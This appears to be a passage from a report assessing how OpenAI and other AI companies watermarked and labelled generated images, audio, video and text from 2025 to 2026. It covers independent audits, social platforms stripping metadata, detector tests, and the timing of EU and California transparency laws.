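The reviews discussed so far graded companies' descriptions of their marks. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) of Maastricht University looked for the marks themselves in the output of 50 widely used image generators. They made at least two images with each generator, one from the prompt "A PhD student" and one from a request for a deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They read each file's metadata, ran C2PA's verification tool and the two watermark detectors they could obtain, and searched the products' documentation and public code for mentions of marking.

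Nineteen of the 50 generators (38%) used some machine-readable mark, though five of them marked only some of their images. Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models marked their output. Images from ChatGPT and from Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E, carried C2PA metadata, but the researchers found no watermark in them. Images from Google's Gemini had both metadata and an invisible watermark. This difference did not appear in the academic scorecard, which had given OpenAI and Google the same full marks.

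The researchers independently confirmed that ChatGPT's images had metadata when a user saved them. They did not test how long the metadata lasted, but they doubted that metadata alone would satisfy the EU AI Act, which, like the pledge, asks for "robust" marking.

They also warned that a company's marks do not automatically carry over to other firms' apps that use its models through an API, and gave OpenAI as an example. Their evidence about OpenAI is thin, because they listed only two outside products as using DALL-E. Bing attached metadata. DaVinci, a mobile app, had no mark, but it also offered a rival's model, and they didn't record which model made the test images.

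### What social media platforms did to the marks

OpenAI released a new version of Sora as a social video app in autumn 2025. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters generated a clip with Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials issued by OpenAI, and posted it to eight platforms using the default settings. All eight stripped the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed anything about the clip's origin, in a description viewers had to click to read.

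One clip can show that platforms were discarding metadata, but it can't show how often they label AI content by other means. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger audit that October, publishing 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third.

Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and the results were better. According to its article *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the items they received, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images.

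Some of these failures began with the companies that made the generators. Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to images from its meta.ai service, although it sits on the C2PA's steering committee. By contrast, IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reports in its commentary on the audit, *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, that OpenAI and Google both attached C2PA metadata, and that Pinterest read OpenAI's but not Google's.

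It would be unfair to blame OpenAI for a label that LinkedIn or Instagram removed. But the company acknowledged in early 2024 that most social media platforms remove metadata, and it then took more than two years to add a second mark to its images that could survive the upload.

### What was missing before anyone uploaded a video

OpenAI said at the launch of the new Sora that all its videos carried C2PA metadata. Three checks suggest that this was not always true of the files people ended up with:

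- The Post reported that the version of Sora for software developers added neither the metadata nor the visible logo.
- *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes downloads from Sora's website. Videos with the visible logo had no metadata. Videos that subscribers to the $200-a-month plan downloaded without the logo did have it.
- In January 2026, a writer for The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* found that Sora's download button preserved the metadata, while right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a clean file.

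The last two are quick checks by individuals, and OpenAI may have changed Sora between them. But none of the three involved a social media platform, so OpenAI was responsible for these gaps.

The visible logo was easy to remove. Indicator cropped it out of a fake video of a fire, and Instagram, LinkedIn and YouTube all failed to label the result. Free websites also offered to erase the logo. OpenAI also placed an invisible marker in Sora videos and said it could detect the marker "with high accuracy", but only its own staff could use the detector.

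Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, tested whether chatbots could recognize Sora videos as AI-generated. They did the test for NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources. They made 20 Sora videos of false news stories, removed the logo with a free tool, and asked three chatbots "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each video. ChatGPT failed to identify the videos as AI-generated in 37 of 40 answers, xAI's Grok in 38 and Google's Gemini in 31. With the logo in place, ChatGPT's failures fell to three.

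An OpenAI spokesperson, Niko Felix, acknowledged to NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot tell whether material is AI-generated. ChatGPT disclosed this limitation in only 2.5% of the tests. In a New York Times test, republished as The Star's *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026), ChatGPT also failed to recognise a still image moments after creating it.

ChatGPT wasn't reading OpenAI's marks, so these failures show how little the public could do with the marks, not that the marks were weak. Gemini was nearly as bad with Sora's videos, but it recognised all five images that NewsGuard made with Google's own generator, even after the testers removed the visible watermarks. Google had connected Gemini to the SynthID detector, and OpenAI had no equivalent for its users.

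### OpenAI's changes in 2026

On 19 May 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* that images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API would carry Google's SynthID watermark as well as C2PA metadata. It also released a preview of a public verification tool that looks for both. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID*, OpenAI was the first major rival to put Google's watermark in its output.

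On 31 July, three years and ten days after signing the pledge, OpenAI extended SynthID to "supported audio", including audio from ChatGPT and the API. The verification tool began accepting audio files, and developers could run the same checks through an API. This largely settled the earlier uncertainty about whether speech from the public API carried a watermark.

A very small test that May showed the benefit of a second mark. For iGeeksBlog's *I tested OpenAI's image verification tool with ChatGPT and Gemini images*, a reviewer uploaded two ChatGPT images, and the tool recognised both. The tool found no Content Credentials in one of them, so it relied on the watermark alone. Under OpenAI's earlier system, that image would have had no readable mark. Two images are too few to estimate an error rate.

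Text watermarking followed on 5 October, for the EU only. Southern's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026) reports that the watermark covers ChatGPT and Codex, and that API customers can choose to use it. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes a phased introduction that gives researchers access to the detector first.

The text watermark is much easier to remove than OpenAI's earlier statements suggested. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the detector caught about 80% of marked 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) when set to wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked ones. Changing a quarter of the words cut that to 17%. In 2024, OpenAI had called its unreleased watermark highly accurate even against paraphrasing, though the company may now use a different method. Longer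 passages are easier to detect, but a student who changes one word in four will probably avoid detection.

### What the verification tool can and cannot establish

A positive result from the verification tool is strong evidence that an image came from OpenAI's tools. OpenAI says that either signal is enough to show this and that errors are rare, though it gives no error rate. The result concerns only the image's origin. A real photograph edited in ChatGPT could carry the mark, and so could an honest illustration that somebody reposted with a false caption.

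A negative result is much weaker evidence. It means that the tool found no supported signal, which can happen even with an OpenAI image. A platform may have stripped the metadata, or heavy editing may have damaged the watermark. The image may also come from an unsupported product or predate the marks. Pictures from other companies' generators will normally produce a negative result too.

Suppose that a journalist checks 100 suspicious images, that 40 of them came from OpenAI, and that the tool finds a signal in 30 of those. (These numbers are invented.) Seventy images come back with no signal, and ten of the seventy are OpenAI's:

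10 ÷ 70 ≈ 14%

So about one in seven of the "clean" images would still be from OpenAI, before counting any from other generators.

An older image, such as a DALL-E 3 picture from 2024, has no SynthID watermark, so the tool cannot identify it once a platform has removed its metadata. OpenAI designed its image classifier for that situation. It describes the public tool as building on what it learned from the classifier, but the tool checks only for metadata and watermarks.

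Video is the largest remaining gap. OpenAI's verification page lists images, audio files and PDFs as supported. The EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, reported that journalists were uploading screenshots from videos as a workaround. OpenAI has withdrawn Sora, but videos made with it are still online, and the company never announced public access to the detector for their invisible marker. It has also not announced a default watermark for text outside the EU, and it is somewhat unclear which audio the verification page supports.

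### The test of thirteen companies' detectors

In August 2026, Indicator and WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, published what they called the first comprehensive census and evaluation of detection tools provided by AI companies. They used estimates from the web analytics firms Semrush and Similarweb to choose thirteen companies whose products had enough monthly traffic to fall under a new California law.

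The tests covered five signatories of the White House commitments: Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The others tested were ElevenLabs, Grok, HeyGen, Midjourney, Mistral, Suno, Synthesia and TikTok. The testers left out Anthropic because it doesn't generate photorealistic images or videos.

The reviewers looked for a dedicated public detector from each of the thirteen companies and ran 243 tests in all. Seven companies did not appear to have one. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised every test image from the company's own generator.

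Indicator's free summary names neither the seven companies nor the one with the perfect score, and only paying members can see the individual results. OpenAI, Google and Meta all had public tools by then, so if Indicator counted all three, at least two of them missed some of their own images. It is unclear whether Indicator counted Microsoft. The academic scorecard credited Microsoft with a tool that reads Content Credentials, but Indicator may not have counted a general C2PA checker as a dedicated detector.

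The headline result also doesn't distinguish a detector that missed one image from one that missed most of them, since both would fall short of a perfect score. The tests took place within weeks of the legal deadline, when several of the tools were new.

According to EBU, Reuters found in July that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. EBU staff saw Google's detector fail on a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image. EBU did not report a comparable failure for OpenAI, but it expected OpenAI to have the same problems with heavy compression and tampering because OpenAI now uses Google's watermark.

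Google's researchers have published the best figures for that watermark. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a version of SynthID for outside partners caught 99.72% of marked images under the worst-case edits the researchers tried, while wrongly flagging one unmarked image in a thousand. The next-best system caught 83.37%. Google was testing its own product, and the test does not measure how OpenAI's tool performs on images that have circulated for a month.

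### How far behind Google OpenAI was

By 2026, OpenAI was adopting technology that Google already had. The table draws on Rijsbosch and colleagues, the EBU, Rijo, and Indicator's account of what both companies launched in May 2026.

| Measure | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible watermark in images | May 2026 | In use before the 2025 Maastricht test |
| Public check for its own images | May 2026 | Late 2025, in the Gemini app |
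| Public check for its own audio | July 2026 | By May 2026 |
| Public check for its own video | None | December 2025 |
| Text watermark | EU, announced October 2026 | In use by 2024 |

Google was slow to open its detectors, too. It introduced its SynthID Detector website in May 2025 but limited access to selected journalists, media professionals and researchers for more than a year. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (November 2025) noted that only approved users could check text for Google's watermark.

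Google opened the website to everyone on 6 October 2026, according to Rijo, or on 7 October, according to Simons (2026) in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*. The site reads SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, and Google says Apple's will follow. Users have to sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account.

Google's SynthID site is more useful than OpenAI's tool for someone who doesn't know which company made an image, because OpenAI's tool recognises only OpenAI's marks. But OpenAI's tool also checks C2PA metadata, while Google's site checks only for the watermark. Google's site accepts video, but that doesn't help with Sora, since OpenAI has announced SynthID only for images and audio.

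### Did the pledge cause these changes?

In its guide to AI labels, Indicator named the White House commitments and the EU AI Act as reasons for AI companies to develop watermarks. But it was already calling the commitments "now-defunct" in autumn 2025, months before OpenAI adopted SynthID.

The legal duties fit the timing better. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to ensure that AI output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marking must be as robust as is technically feasible. Unlike the pledge, the article covers text, and a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

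| Date in 2026 | Law and guidance | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May | | SynthID in images; public verification tool |
| 10 June | European Commission publishes a voluntary code of practice on marking AI content | Announces its support the next day |
| 20 July | Commission publishes guidelines on the transparency rules | |
| 31 July | | SynthID in audio; verification by API |
| 2 August | EU transparency duties and the California AI Transparency Act begin to apply | |
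| 5 October | | Text watermark for the EU |
| 2 December | Date by which all providers in the EU must make their content detectable | |

The dates of the code and guidelines come from two law firms, Wilson Sonsini (*EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice*, 2026) and DLA Piper (2026). CADE's *EU begins enforcing AI Act transparency rules* (2026) confirms the 2 August date for the EU duties, and the California and December dates come from Indicator. California's law requires AI providers with at least a million users to offer a public detector. In the EU, according to Indicator, only the 82 companies that signed the relevant part of the code agreed to build one.

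OpenAI released its image tool before the code came out, but it had helped to draft the code and knew what to expect. OpenAI's *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) presents SynthID and the verification tool as part of the company's contribution to the code's aims. It dates OpenAI's work on provenance standards from 2024. Neither this statement nor the May announcement mentions the White House pledge. OpenAI's *EU AI Act* help page also lists the watermark, the metadata and the verification tools among its compliance resources.

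Companies that never made the pledge also marked their content. Ten firms in the Maastricht study ran their own image models. All four signatories among them used some mark, as did four of the six others: Ideogram, Midjourney, Runway and xAI. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggested that large companies might use marks to keep AI images out of their training data or off their own platforms. ElevenLabs and Kakao, also outside the pledge, were adopting SynthID at the same time as OpenAI.

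The pledge may still have helped earlier. OpenAI said in May 2026 that it had been "building toward this for some time", and pointed to its Voice Engine watermark and Sora's visible logo. It also put SynthID in images and audio worldwide. EU law alone wouldn't explain that, though California's law gave OpenAI a reason to act outside Europe.

The case for legal pressure is clearest with text. The pledge did not require a text watermark, and OpenAI held back its earlier one. When it later announced a text watermark for ChatGPT, it turned it on by default only in the EU, saying this was "to comply with the EU AI Act".
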